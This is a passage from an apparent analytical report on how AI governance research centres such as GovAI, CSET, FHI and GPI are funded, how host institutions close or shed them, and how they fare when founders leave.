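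The conflict-of-interest policy that followed is stricter than many. GovAI asks anyone with a moderate or strong conflict to withdraw from the decision, and anyone with a strong conflict not to offer an opinion on it. It takes no donations from for-profit organisations and refuses any gift that might compromise its accuracy. Ben Garfinkel, who had no post at DeepMind, got the final say on most decisions.

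Recusal rules work best at preventing people with a conflict of interest from altering research. If GovAI were about to publish a ranking that put DeepMind last, Dafoe would clearly have to recuse himself. The rules work badly at preventing influence over which topics get studied, because when nobody proposes a study, there is no decision to withdraw from. The policy also doesn't limit how much money GovAI can take from one donor.

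The advisory board that GovAI announced at its relaunch had the same weakness. Its members were Dafoe, Ajeya Cotra, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Toby Ord. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, GovAI's largest funder, and Toner and McCauley sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board. Counting Dafoe, four of the five had a role at an AI company or the main funder. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it left few members who could independently judge a dispute with either.

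GovAI has since stopped listing Dafoe on its board of directors and has dropped "industry" from its list of board members' backgrounds. Its published work doesn't settle whether the DeepMind link mattered. In 2023 GovAI researchers led a prominent paper in favour of regulating the most capable models, a position that a company hostile to all regulation would have disliked. But their co-authors included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft, and critics of licensing argue that it protects such companies from smaller rivals.

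### A building from one donor

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has a single, much larger benefactor, Stephen Schwarzman. According to the institute, it has moved into the Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, which he made possible with gifts of £185m, the largest in Oxford's history. Schwarzman runs the investment firm Blackstone, one of the world's biggest owners of data centres, so he has a large financial interest in how governments treat AI.

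The donor's influence over the institute is probably smaller than the sum suggests. He can't take back a finished building, whereas a funder who gives £1m a year can stop next year. The institute belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, and a philosopher there with an established post would keep her job if she criticised data centres. The risk is greater among Oxford's leaders, who may hope for another gift and could prefer an institute that writes about care homes and copyright to one that investigates who owns the computers used for AI. There is no evidence that they have acted on such a preference, but an outsider would struggle to find any, since university leaders steer research mainly through appointments and budgets.

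### One funder in many accounts

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) supplies most of the field's money, so its share of each organisation's income roughly measures its leverage there. By July 2022, GovAI had received nearly $3m from Open Philanthropy, more than $600,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $170,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy gave roughly 80% of that total.

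Tax filings can make an organisation look more diversified than it is. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30m in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, openly gave 39% of it. Another 59% came through donor-advised funds, charitable accounts that let donors give without appearing in the recipient's records. Moskovitz and Tuna's share could therefore be anywhere from about 39% to 98%.

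Money can also pass through another grantee. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that when IAPS started in 2023, it got its funding from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had received $2.7m from Open Philanthropy for work on AI governance. On paper, the two organisations had different funders.

| Organisation | Type | Largest known funder | Dependence |
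|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Independent think tank | Coefficient Giving | About 80% of listed grants to July 2022 |
| IAPS | Independent think tank | Coefficient Giving | $11.5m over two years |
| RAND | Independent think tank | US government | Coefficient probably about 5% in 2023 |
| CSET | University-based think tank | Coefficient Giving | Main funder since its launch |
| CFI | University centre | Leverhulme Trust | £10m founding grant |
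| Institute for Ethics in AI | University centre | Stephen Schwarzman | Building from gifts of £185m |

The estimate for RAND assumes an income of a little over $300m a year, most of it from federal agencies. RAND as a whole could easily do without Coefficient's money, but its AI researchers probably couldn't. Coefficient's gifts for RAND's work on emerging technology came to $32m between 2023 and May 2025, including the $2.5m listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*. Georgetown and CSET are in much the same position, because the university has thousands of donors while the centre has one that matters most.

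A large host therefore makes a team more independent only if it would keep paying the team's salaries for a while after a quarrel with the funder. RAND and Georgetown could both afford to. A grantee can ask its host to promise this in writing before the grant starts, and a funder who wants credible findings has good reason to insist on it. Even then, the host may give way for its own reasons, as Stanford's Internet Observatory found when the pressure came from politicians.

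## Why do host institutions close or shed research centres?

Hosts usually close a research centre because its burdens have come to outweigh its benefits to them, even when someone else funds it. The university can spend the centre's money only on the centre, and in return must provide managers, lawyers and its own reputation. Such closures can puzzle funders, because a centre with millions in the bank seems to cost its university nothing. The best-documented case is Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed with much of its largest grant unspent.

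### From a three-year grant to closure

FHI started in 2005 with enough money for three years, from a gift of more than £70m to Oxford by James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist. At first Nick Bostrom had only three salaried researchers. They wrote a lot of conventional academic work, partly because their grants and the faculty members on appointment panels required it. In his final report, Sandberg counts 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

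The institute grew quickly after 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018, and it had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (Ough, 2024) reports that the institute was by then larger than the Faculty of Philosophy that housed it, and that most of its staff weren't philosophers.

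*The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a chapter of Ough's later book, describes a 2019 exercise in which staff at the Future of Humanity Institute listed threats to the institute's existence and voted on them. Many suggested some form of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. A hiring freeze and a ban on fundraising began in late 2020.

FHI then shrank for more than three years. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who led its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. When Tanya Singh, a senior administrator, left in June 2022, the headcount was back to its 2017 level. The faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom for seven months over an old email, and late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March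 2024 when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### How a faculty can close a centre that has money

The faculty could close FHI by stopping new appointments and waiting for contracts to end, without seizing its grant or dismissing anyone mid-contract. If a centre has 40 people on three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, and can neither renew the contracts nor hire replacements, about 27 people remain after one year, 13 after two and none after three. FHI lasted slightly longer than this because the faculty sometimes relaxed the freeze after negotiation.

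FHI had chosen short contracts deliberately. Sandberg explains that firing people at Oxford is practically impossible, so contracts of two or three years were the only way to take a chance on unusual candidates. Perhaps 30% of those hired got an extension. But this later let the faculty end everyone's job by not renewing the contracts. British law treats the expiry of a fixed-term contract as a dismissal, so the university needs a fair reason. A genuine decision to stop the work is normally enough if the university consults the staff, even if money remains to continue it.

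The philosopher Richard Chappell raised another problem with the contracts in a comment under Pablo's post about the final report. Mid-career academics seldom give up a permanent job for a temporary one, so FHI probably had fewer people with the standing to defend it inside the university.

The faculty could also block new funding. Early in the pandemic, Jan Kulveit led a Covid forecasting project at FHI, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay for a global version. The university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because FHI would have used it to hire outside software engineers, so the expansion never happened.

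| What the host controls | How it can use this | What happened at FHI |
|---|---|---|
| New posts | Refuse to approve them | Freeze from 2020, with occasional exceptions |
| Fixed-term contracts | Let them expire | Decision in late 2023 to renew none |
| Grant agreements | Decline to sign | No worldwide Covid forecasts |
| Administrators | Decide how many to provide | Part-time cover after Singh left |
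| The director | Suspend him | Seven months in 2023 |
| Website and computers | Withdraw access | No website updates from 2022 |
| Moves to another department | Withhold consent | Talks with the physics faculty failed |

Much of the money went unspent because of the freeze. If FHI had employed 40 staff at £80,000 each a year, including overhead, it would have spent £13.3m in about four years. A pseudonymous commenter under Pablo's post put the 2020 balance at £10m or more, but relied on the final report, which gives no such figure. Neither Oxford nor Open Philanthropy seems to have said publicly what happened to the unspent money.

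Open Philanthropy had surprisingly little power over the faculty. FHI asked it to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff told Ough that this was badly received. A funder's usual threat is to withdraw its money, which works only if the host wants that money. The faculty evidently didn't want it very much, since it had forbidden FHI to raise any more.

### Was it Oxford's fault or FHI's?

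Almost all the detailed evidence comes from FHI's side. Several staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018, but Timpson declined to comment. The university told Ough only that it regularly reviews how it organises research and had decided to close FHI after such a review. *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, a 2024 post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, notes that the faculty has never published its reasons for the freeze. Bostrom says the university told him that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI.

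Sandberg blames FHI's closure on "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and getting one small grant into FHI's account did take 308 emails. But slow procedures can't be the whole explanation, because the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same faculty and later shared a building with FHI, could still hire during FHI's hiring freeze. The faculty must have had some objection to FHI in particular.

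The faculty may have objected that FHI no longer produced work it valued. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that philosophers cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". In its early years, FHI had needed conventional papers to win academic grants. Open Philanthropy's flexible funding removed that need, which freed FHI's researchers but also gave their host less reason to keep them.

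FHI also made enemies through carelessness. Its staff used Gmail instead of the university's system and travelled without risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These offences are trivial, but an administrator who keeps dealing with them may reasonably doubt that the institute will follow the rules when it matters.

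Sandberg accepts that FHI was partly to blame. He writes that it didn't invest enough in university politics and made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who managed FHI before helping to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was harsher in a comment on Pablo's post. He wrote that Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship with the faculty was probably the largest single cause of the closure. Ó hÉigeartaigh had partly repaired that relationship himself for a time. He also disliked FHI praising administrators for working absurd hours when it could have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary.

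Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter supports this criticism. In it, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough reports that Singh, who was at times Bostrom's executive assistant, knocked on Bostrom's office door only seven or eight times in five years. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thinks it set FHI back by about a year.

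Carrick Flynn, another former administrator, disagrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh and wrote that "Oxford killed it". They may both be partly right. Ó hÉigeartaigh had left well before the freeze, and he accepts that by then animosity on both sides might have made the relationship impossible to repair.

The most public controversy came in January 2023, when Bostrom learned that a critic was about to release an email he had written in 1996 and published it himself with an apology. The email claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and included a racial slur. The university suspended him, and in August it told him that it didn't consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. The affair can't have caused a freeze that began more than two years earlier. Bostrom says that when he asked, the university told him the affair had not influenced the closure, and Oxford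 has not contradicted him.

The suspension still hurt FHI at a bad time. Bostrom couldn't contact his colleagues, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for Bostrom, as director. FHI's reputation had already suffered in late 2022 when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business collapsed, because some FHI staff had been involved in his philanthropic plans.

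The university's reason is believable. A small faculty was managing an institute bigger than itself, and perhaps received little of the overhead from the institute's grants. But within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff and a promise of big-picture thinking about AI. So the faculty was willing to house AI research, at least on a smaller scale. Most likely FHI outgrew the faculty and neglected it, and the faculty then found it easier to let the institute shrink than to build an arrangement that could support it.

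Senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive to run FHI while Bostrom led the research. They also discussed moving FHI to an Oxford college or to the physics faculty. They suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the move to physics, though nobody has published proof. They could also have left Oxford, as GovAI did in 2021, but they valued the university's name. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020, when FHI still had most of its people.

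### The Global Priorities Institute behaved better and closed too

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) is a rough test of whether FHI could have saved itself by acting more like an ordinary academic centre. GPI opened in January 2018 with £2m from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2m from two private donors, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*. It also had a second partner inside Oxford, the Department of Economics. GPI's job advertisement, *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, offered a four-year contract in the Faculty of Philosophy in partnership with that department.

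GPI had a strong academic record when it closed at the end of July 2025, after seven and a half years. Its staff had published in leading philosophy journals, including *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Its affiliates, who mostly worked at other universities, had published in leading economics journals such as *Econometrica*. GPI also ran 20 academic workshops, and its junior economists went on to universities such as MIT, Stanford and Chicago. In November 2024 Ough described it as "more academically legible" than FHI and noted that it had survived the faculty's bureaucracy.

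No reason for the Global Priorities Institute's closure is public. Its closing page describes its achievements and the parts of its work that other researchers will continue. The institute had published new research agendas eight months before it closed. Either it didn't yet expect to close, or it wanted to leave a guide for later researchers.

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) may have run out of money. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, gave £2,065,000 towards its operating costs through Effective Ventures, a charity outside the university, and later recommended another £2,395,000 through both Effective Ventures and Oxford. Open Philanthropy therefore continued its support after the initial gift, but the grants don't show whether it later refused a renewal or GPI stopped asking.

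Leadership is another possible explanation. Hilary Greaves, the founding director, had handed over to the economist Eva Vivalt in 2023. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was on leave from the University of Toronto and would return that autumn to teach. A director with a permanent job elsewhere may well go back to it, leaving the institute to find a successor. The faculty may also have wanted GPI to close, but no published evidence supports this over the other explanations.

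Good journal papers probably helped the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) avoid the hiring freeze that the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) faced, but GPI still closed. We can't infer from the two closures whether Oxford is an unusually bad host for such centres, because FHI and GPI shared a main funder as well as a faculty.

### When politicians make a centre expensive

Stanford's Internet Observatory, which studied the abuse of social media, lost most of its staff after legal and political attacks made it costly to defend. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, founded it in 2019 with a $5m gift from Craig Newmark, the creator of Craigslist. During the 2020 election its researchers worked with the University of Washington and two other groups to track false claims about voting, and they reported some posts to the platforms. Republicans accused the researchers of helping the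 government censor conservatives. Jim Jordan, the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed Stanford in April 2023, and a conservative legal group sued the university and its researchers the next month.

In June 2024 the newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was dismantling the observatory. Stamos had stepped down the previous November. Stanford had not renewed the contract of the research manager, Renée DiResta, and had told other staff to look for jobs elsewhere. According to Platformer, the lawsuits and investigations had cost the university millions of dollars in legal fees.

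Stanford denied that it had given in to outside pressure. It said that the observatory's founding grants were about to run out, and that its child safety work, journal and conference would continue under new leadership. Pressure and expiring grants may both have been causes. A university that has spent millions on a centre's legal fees is less likely to pay its researchers between grants, so pressure can end most of a centre's work even if the university never decides to give in.

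Winning in court doesn't necessarily save a centre. About two weeks after Platformer's report, the Supreme Court rejected a related case against the Biden administration because the plaintiffs lacked standing, but the observatory's team was already breaking up. Stanford had spent money and staff time on the subpoenas and lawsuits regardless of the outcome.

The University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public faced the same accusations and stayed open. Two of its founders, Kate Starbird and Jevin West, were professors on the university's permanent faculty, while Stamos and DiResta held no such posts. The centres also differed in funding and in how their universities responded, so this comparison can't prove that permanent posts made the difference. But the university would still have employed Starbird and West if their centre had closed, so it had less to gain from closing the centre.

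AI governance centres could face similar attacks. Ted Cruz's letter about RAND's work on President Biden's executive order was a mild version of what Stanford went through. A 10% overhead payment won't cover a serious lawsuit, so a funder that supports politically sensitive work at a university should consider paying for legal defence separately.

### When a university is short of money

University College London (UCL) had a financial reason for closing its Institute of Advanced Studies, which supported interdisciplinary work in the humanities and social sciences. Times Higher Education's *UCL axes ‘utopian’ Institute of Advanced Studies* (2026) reports that the institute would disband at the end of July 2026 because it was "not sustainable" in its current form. The institute opened in 2015 and had several dozen research fellows but only a handful of permanent academics and professional staff.

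*UCL to close progressive Institute of Advanced Studies*, a student magazine article (Wright, 2026), reports that members think the closure reflects a wider devaluation of the humanities and social sciences at British universities, as well as a budget problem. These explanations are compatible, because managers who have to make cuts must decide which work matters least. The institute's statement described its impact as "often immeasurable", which may well be true of good research but doesn't help much when a finance committee is comparing departments.

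The closure also affected more than 20 research centres and networks at the institute, including one on genocide and another on racism. UCL may have had no complaint about any of them. A funder who supports a centre inside a larger institute therefore needs to know both whether the university likes the centre and how secure the institute is.

A centre funded by outside grants is safer from this kind of cut, because closing it saves the university less, but it isn't completely safe. If it ran ten foundation projects like the earlier British example, each leaving the university £50,000 short, the accounts would show a loss of £500,000. Most of that loss would remain if the centre closed, because the university would still have to pay for the buildings and central offices, but a manager looking for savings may overlook this.

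### A think tank lets a team go

Independent think tanks also host research teams and sometimes shed them. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a European policy think tank that covers several new technologies. In *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*, CFG announced that its board was moving its current work on advanced AI to Arq, an independent foundation led by Max Reddel. CFG had spent two years building the team. Its stated reason for the move is that the field changes so fast that it needs its own institution.

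Organisations rarely make internal disputes public, so the friendly tone isn't strong evidence that everyone wanted the split. CFG will also keep doing some work on AI, so the two organisations could compete for the same grants. Still, the advanced AI programme has a leader and a new organisation with its own finances, whereas FHI's remaining staff had to find new jobs separately.

Splits are probably easier at think tanks because the staff lose less by leaving. A researcher who leaves Oxford gives up a famous affiliation and perhaps access to doctoral students. The prospect of losing these helped keep FHI's staff in place while the institute declined. A team that leaves a think tank can often take its most useful contacts and most of its reputation with it, if its funders agree to follow.

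Research can also survive a less friendly split. When New America parted with Barry Lynn's team in 2017, after the dispute over Google, the team set up the Open Markets Institute and kept studying monopolies. Lynn already had colleagues and a public profile, and the dispute attracted sympathetic attention. A less well-known team might not have survived the same split.

### How much warning does a funder get?

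The warning time varied from several years to nothing that an outsider could see.

| Centre | Early warning | Time until closure or break-up |
|---|---|---|
| FHI | Hiring freeze, late 2020 | About three and a half years |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Subpoena, April 2023 | 14 months |
| UCL Institute of Advanced Studies | Closure announcement, February 2026 | Five months |
| GPI | None public | Unknown |

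Temporary contracts were common at these centres, but most researchers at surviving centres have them too, so they are a poor warning sign. A gap in leadership is a better one. The university had suspended Bostrom the year before FHI closed, Stamos had left Stanford's observatory seven months before its break-up, and GPI's founding director had handed over two years before it closed. At UCL, the two deputy directors were the ones discussing the centre's future with management. But leaders sometimes leave because they see that a centre is failing, so replacing them quickly may not save it.

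The clearest warning sign is that a centre has money for a post but can't get permission to fill it. A funder can spot this without knowing university politics by comparing the centre's spending with its budget every six months. If the centre planned to spend £3m on staff and has spent £1.5m, the funder should ask which posts are empty and who is holding them up. One slow appointment may mean little, but a year of refusals suggests the host wants the centre to shrink.

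By that point the funder may have little influence left, so it is better to settle the terms before the first payment. The grant agreement could require a year's notice of closure and let the team take its data and any unspent money to a new employer. The funder could also pay in yearly instalments, each conditional on the host approving the posts in the budget. Oxford might have refused such terms in 2018, in which case Open Philanthropy could have made a smaller grant or asked an outside charity to hold most of the money.

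## What happens when the founder leaves?

A founder's departure threatens university centres and independent think tanks in different ways. A university centre may exist only because one person holds a post that qualifies them to run it, so it can lose its standing when they resign. A think tank keeps its legal identity when its founder leaves, but its funders may have been backing the founder more than the organisation. Even so, three of the field's best-known groups have survived a founder's departure. Georgetown's CSET has changed director twice, GovAI lost its director and separated from its university in the same year, and AI Now has continued after both its founders stopped leading it.

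### Who can take over?

Universities normally require each research grant to have a principal investigator, who is responsible for the work and the spending. Many let only professors, or researchers above a certain grade, fill this role, and some apply a similar rule to the directors of centres. Suppose the founder of a 12-person centre is its only professor, and she resigns. Her deputy, a former civil servant on a two-year contract, may know the work better than anyone else but not qualify to lead it. The university can ask another professor to step in, though he has his own research and may see the centre as a chore. It can also advertise a new professorship, but an academic search often takes a year and someone has to pay for the post. The founder may also ask to take her grants to her new employer, and funders often agree, so the centre can lose that money as well as its leader.

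A think tank's board can meet the same week the founder leaves and appoint the deputy, or anyone else. When RAND needed a new president in 2022, its board chose Jason Matheny, who had recently been running technology policy at the White House. He didn't need a professorship or a faculty's approval. Board chair Michael Leiter announced the choice on 7 June and Matheny started on 5 July, according to citybiz's *Jason Matheny Appointed CEO of RAND Corporation* (2022).

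This freedom is worth less if the board won't use it. Founders often pick the first board members, who may hesitate to plan for a friend's departure, let alone force it. Investors in companies are more willing to replace founders. Noam Wasserman's *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008) found that in a sample of 212 American start-ups, half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time the company was three years old. Investors usually have seats on a start-up's board and can vote a founder out, while philanthropic funders seldom have seats on a think tank's board. A weak founder may therefore last longer at a think tank than at a start-up or at a university centre with an attentive dean.

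University rules also vary more than the example suggests. Georgetown has let people without a conventional academic career run CSET. The current director's highest qualification is a master's degree, according to Helen Toner's biography in CSET (2025). So the danger depends on each university's rules, which a funder can check before making a grant by asking who else could legally direct the centre and hold its money.

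### CSET after Matheny

Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019 with $55m over five years. Its case for the grant relied heavily on Matheny, the founding director. He had led IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency, and was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. Open Philanthropy listed losing him among the main risks of the grant: "Were he to depart, we would need to reconsider our support".

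Matheny left CSET after about two years. In March 2021 he joined the White House, where he coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and also held a senior post in the science office (Nextgov, *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments*, 2021). Dewey Murdick, CSET's director of data science, became interim director. According to an article on CSET's website, Joel Hellman, dean of Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, told staff about the departure in a note that credited Matheny with building CSET into "a major player".

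If Open Philanthropy did reconsider its support, it decided to give more. Five months after Matheny left, it recommended another $38.92m over three years, which Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* describes as general support. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* reports that Open Philanthropy had also added $8m that January, shortly before he left.

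| Grant | Amount | Term | Average per year | Director at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55m | Five years | $11m | Matheny |
| January 2021 | $8m | Not published | Unknown | Matheny |
| August 2021 | $38.92m | Three years | $13m | Murdick |

The three grants add up to $101.9m. CSET put the last increase at $42m, about $3m more than the funder's figure, but gave a similar total of more than $100m for 2019 to 2025.

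Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant "was basically a risk" and that the new one was "validation funding" (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*). In 2019 Open Philanthropy had only a founding team to judge, so Matheny's reputation mattered a great deal. By the renewal, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. A funder could read those and decide whether the work was good enough without him.

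Losing its founder, Matheny, was easier for CSET than it would be for most centres. Nearly three years of the first grant remained when he left, so Murdick didn't have to raise money for salaries in his first month. Open Philanthropy also knew the people who stayed. Murdick, like Matheny, had worked at IARPA, and Toner had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy before joining CSET.

Matheny's next job probably helped too. One of CSET's stated goals was to prepare people for important policy jobs, and its founder had just taken one. Open Philanthropy could reasonably count this as a success for the grant, which would have been harder if he had left to start a rival think tank or after a quarrel with the dean. The renewal shows that a funder's doubts about succession can fade once a centre has a record, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen after a bitter departure in the last year of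 a grant.

### CSET's second succession

CSET started with two people and by 2023 had 63 full-time staff, ten of whom had joined that year. Murdick led it for nearly five years, according to CSET (2025). In September 2025 Toner succeeded him as interim executive director. She had been at CSET since it began, most recently as director of strategy and head of a programme that funded technical research elsewhere.

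Murdick stayed at Georgetown as a professor of the practice, a post for people with experience outside academia, and now studies how students can work with AI without losing the habit of thinking for themselves, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*. This is an advantage of a university host, because a director who steps down can take another job in the same institution and remain available to answer questions, whereas a small think tank rarely has a second senior job to offer.

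Toner kept the interim title for more than seven months. CSET still used it when she testified to the Senate in April 2026, but by July CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director, and Georgetown University's *Helen Toner* gives the same title. A long interim period can make a centre hesitant, because donors and job candidates don't know who will be in charge next year. This one doesn't seem to have stopped Toner from making decisions. According to CSET, during those months she carried out a strategic review and brought in a new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe. The review led to four priorities, including more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI systems.

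CSET doesn't take a house view, which makes a change of director easier. If a think tank's positions are really its director's, a successor has to either defend opinions she doesn't hold or reverse them in public. At CSET, two researchers can publish opposite opinions on the same policy. Toner told CSET in an interview that she respected how Murdick had allowed such disagreement and would try to preserve it.

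The centre has shrunk, though. Its July 2026 staff page lists 49 people, not counting seven non-resident fellows and other affiliates. That is 14 fewer than in 2023 (a 22% fall). It would be unfair to blame the change of director, because the period also includes the end of Murdick's tenure and the 2021 grant was meant to last only through 2025.

Money is probably the harder part of Toner's succession. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top category, $10m or more, in both CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and its later *Funding Policy*. But it isn't on the list of 2025 donors. The 13 donors on that list gave at least $2.45m in total, based on the bottom of each published range, and possibly much more, since the highest range has no upper limit. The lists don't show whether Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has renewed its support, because a new grant would leave it in the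 same top category and a payment under an old one might not count as a 2025 gift.

Other donors will struggle to replace a funder of that size. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a 12-month grant of $275,000 to CSET in October 2024. CSET would need about 47 such grants a year to match the $13m a year it got from the August 2021 award. Murdick inherited years of committed money and secured more within months. Toner took over as that money was due to run out, so funders may learn more from her succession than from his.

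### GovAI loses its professor

GovAI lost its place at Oxford because it depended on one qualifying post. Oxford refused to let GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe, combine his university post with a job at DeepMind, and told the group that its status as an Oxford research centre depended on such an arrangement. GovAI's other researchers and outside funding were not enough to keep it in the university.

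GovAI had already considered setting up a nonprofit, and most of its members worked at other universities, companies and think tanks. Dafoe's new job therefore seems to have settled the timing of a move that some members already favoured. A centre with laboratories or many doctoral students would have found it much harder to leave its university.

The practical side was fairly simple. The Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity, acted as GovAI's fiscal sponsor while GovAI set up its own organisation. GovAI's staff worked in the same building as their old colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers who still had university jobs needed the university's approval to take part.

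Dafoe's role shrank during the move. GovAI had planned to keep him as co-leader, but by the relaunch he was its president, advising and collaborating on research, while Ben Garfinkel ran it as acting director. Garfinkel had been with GovAI and its predecessors for five years, starting with the Yale group before the centre existed. GovAI therefore already had a successor, whereas many think tanks would have to search for one.

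Garfinkel still leads GovAI, which has grown a great deal. At the relaunch its core team had ten people, including him and Dafoe. In 2025 its research team alone grew from 11 to 17, according to GovAI's 2025 annual report. The table shows the growth of its three-month fellowship, which trains people new to the field.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 24 | 36 | 74 |
| Applications | 670 | 9,700 | Not published |
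| Where the fellows worked | Oxford | Oxford | Washington and London |

The 2023 figure for fellows follows from GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), which describes 36 as a 50% increase. Independence can't explain all of this growth, since public interest in AI rose sharply over the same period. But if GovAI had stayed in the Future of Humanity Institute, it could hardly have tripled its fellowship, because it would have faced the Faculty of Philosophy's hiring freeze and then the institute's closure.

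Its funders evidently didn't mind the change of leader either. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)*, an entry in a database of grants, lists two awards from Open Philanthropy that month totalling $2,995,207. That is about as much as Open Philanthropy had given GovAI in total by July 2022. Both awards were for general support, so the funder was trusting Garfinkel's judgement much as it had once trusted Dafoe's. Leaving Oxford did not solve the separate problem of Coefficient Giving's power over GovAI.

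GovAI also trains many of its own senior staff. John Halstead, for example, joined as a research scholar, a temporary post, then became a research fellow and leader of a team that studies how people might misuse AI. GovAI's *Team* lists him as director of research. At least four of the ten people from the relaunch were still on that list in late 2025. One of them, Robert Trager, also helps lead the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, so GovAI has kept a link with the university it had to leave.

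### AI Now loses both founders

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded AI Now at New York University in 2017. At the time, Whittaker worked at Google and Crawford was a researcher at Microsoft. In late 2021 Whittaker went to advise the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection and competition agency, and the next year she became president of Signal, the nonprofit messaging service. Crawford had by then moved on to other academic work.

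Their successors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, had both worked at AI Now earlier and had advised the Commission. They took charge in 2022, around the time the institute left the university. AI Now changed its leaders and its host within about a year, but it kept the same subject and much of the same outlook. It has since published long reports on the power of large technology companies.

GovAI had to leave Oxford because of its founder's job. It is less clear why AI Now left New York University, and nothing public suggests that a rule about its founders forced the move. But a change of leaders is a natural time to reconsider the host university. The founders may have valued the university for its library, its students or a professorship of their own, and their successors may have less use for them.

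### What research says about losing a founder

Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of think tanks or university centres through the departure of a founder. The nearest research is about charities, small companies and individual scientists.

Charities generally don't prepare for their founder to leave, so a funder who assumes that a grantee has a plan will usually be wrong. Marla Cornelius, Rick Moyers and Jeanne Bell surveyed more than 3,000 executive directors of American nonprofits for *Daring to Lead* (2011). About 67% expected to leave within five years, but only 17% said their organisation had a written succession plan. Many of these directors weren't founders, and people often stay longer than they expect.

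Losing a founder without warning can be very damaging. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied Norwegian companies after the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs and found that sales fell by about 60% on average. This is close to a worst case for a think tank, because the companies were mostly small and a founder who dies can't first introduce her successor to the customers. Matheny and Dafoe could both introduce their successors to the funders.

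The effect on research may be much smaller. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and didn't recover. But most of them had their own jobs and laboratories, and a junior researcher whose salary comes from the founder's grant has more to lose.

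A founder's departure can help a field. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Afterwards, the scientists' collaborators published less in the affected fields, but outsiders published more, and the new papers by outsiders were unusually likely to become highly cited. A famous scientist may discourage newcomers without meaning to. If this also happens in AI governance, a funder who insists on keeping a founder in place could be keeping better ideas out. But the gains in the study went to the field as a whole, and a centre would share in them only if it hired some of the newcomers.

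Advisers to nonprofits disagree about whether a founder should then stay away. The usual advice is to make a clean break, so that staff don't take their complaints about the new director to the old one. *Making Founder Successions Work* (Jari Tuomala, Donald Yeh and Katie Smith Milway, 2018) argues that a founder can stay in some role if the transition is orderly. In AI governance, Matheny went into government, while Dafoe stayed with GovAI as president and Whittaker remained an adviser to AI Now. Neither arrangement did any visible harm, though a founder and successor would have good reason to keep any disagreement private.

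### Insiders with time to prove themselves

| Organisation | Who left, and for what | Who took over | Successor's earlier role |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | Matheny, for the White House | Murdick | Director of data science |
| CSET, 2025 | Murdick, later in another Georgetown post | Toner | Director of strategy |
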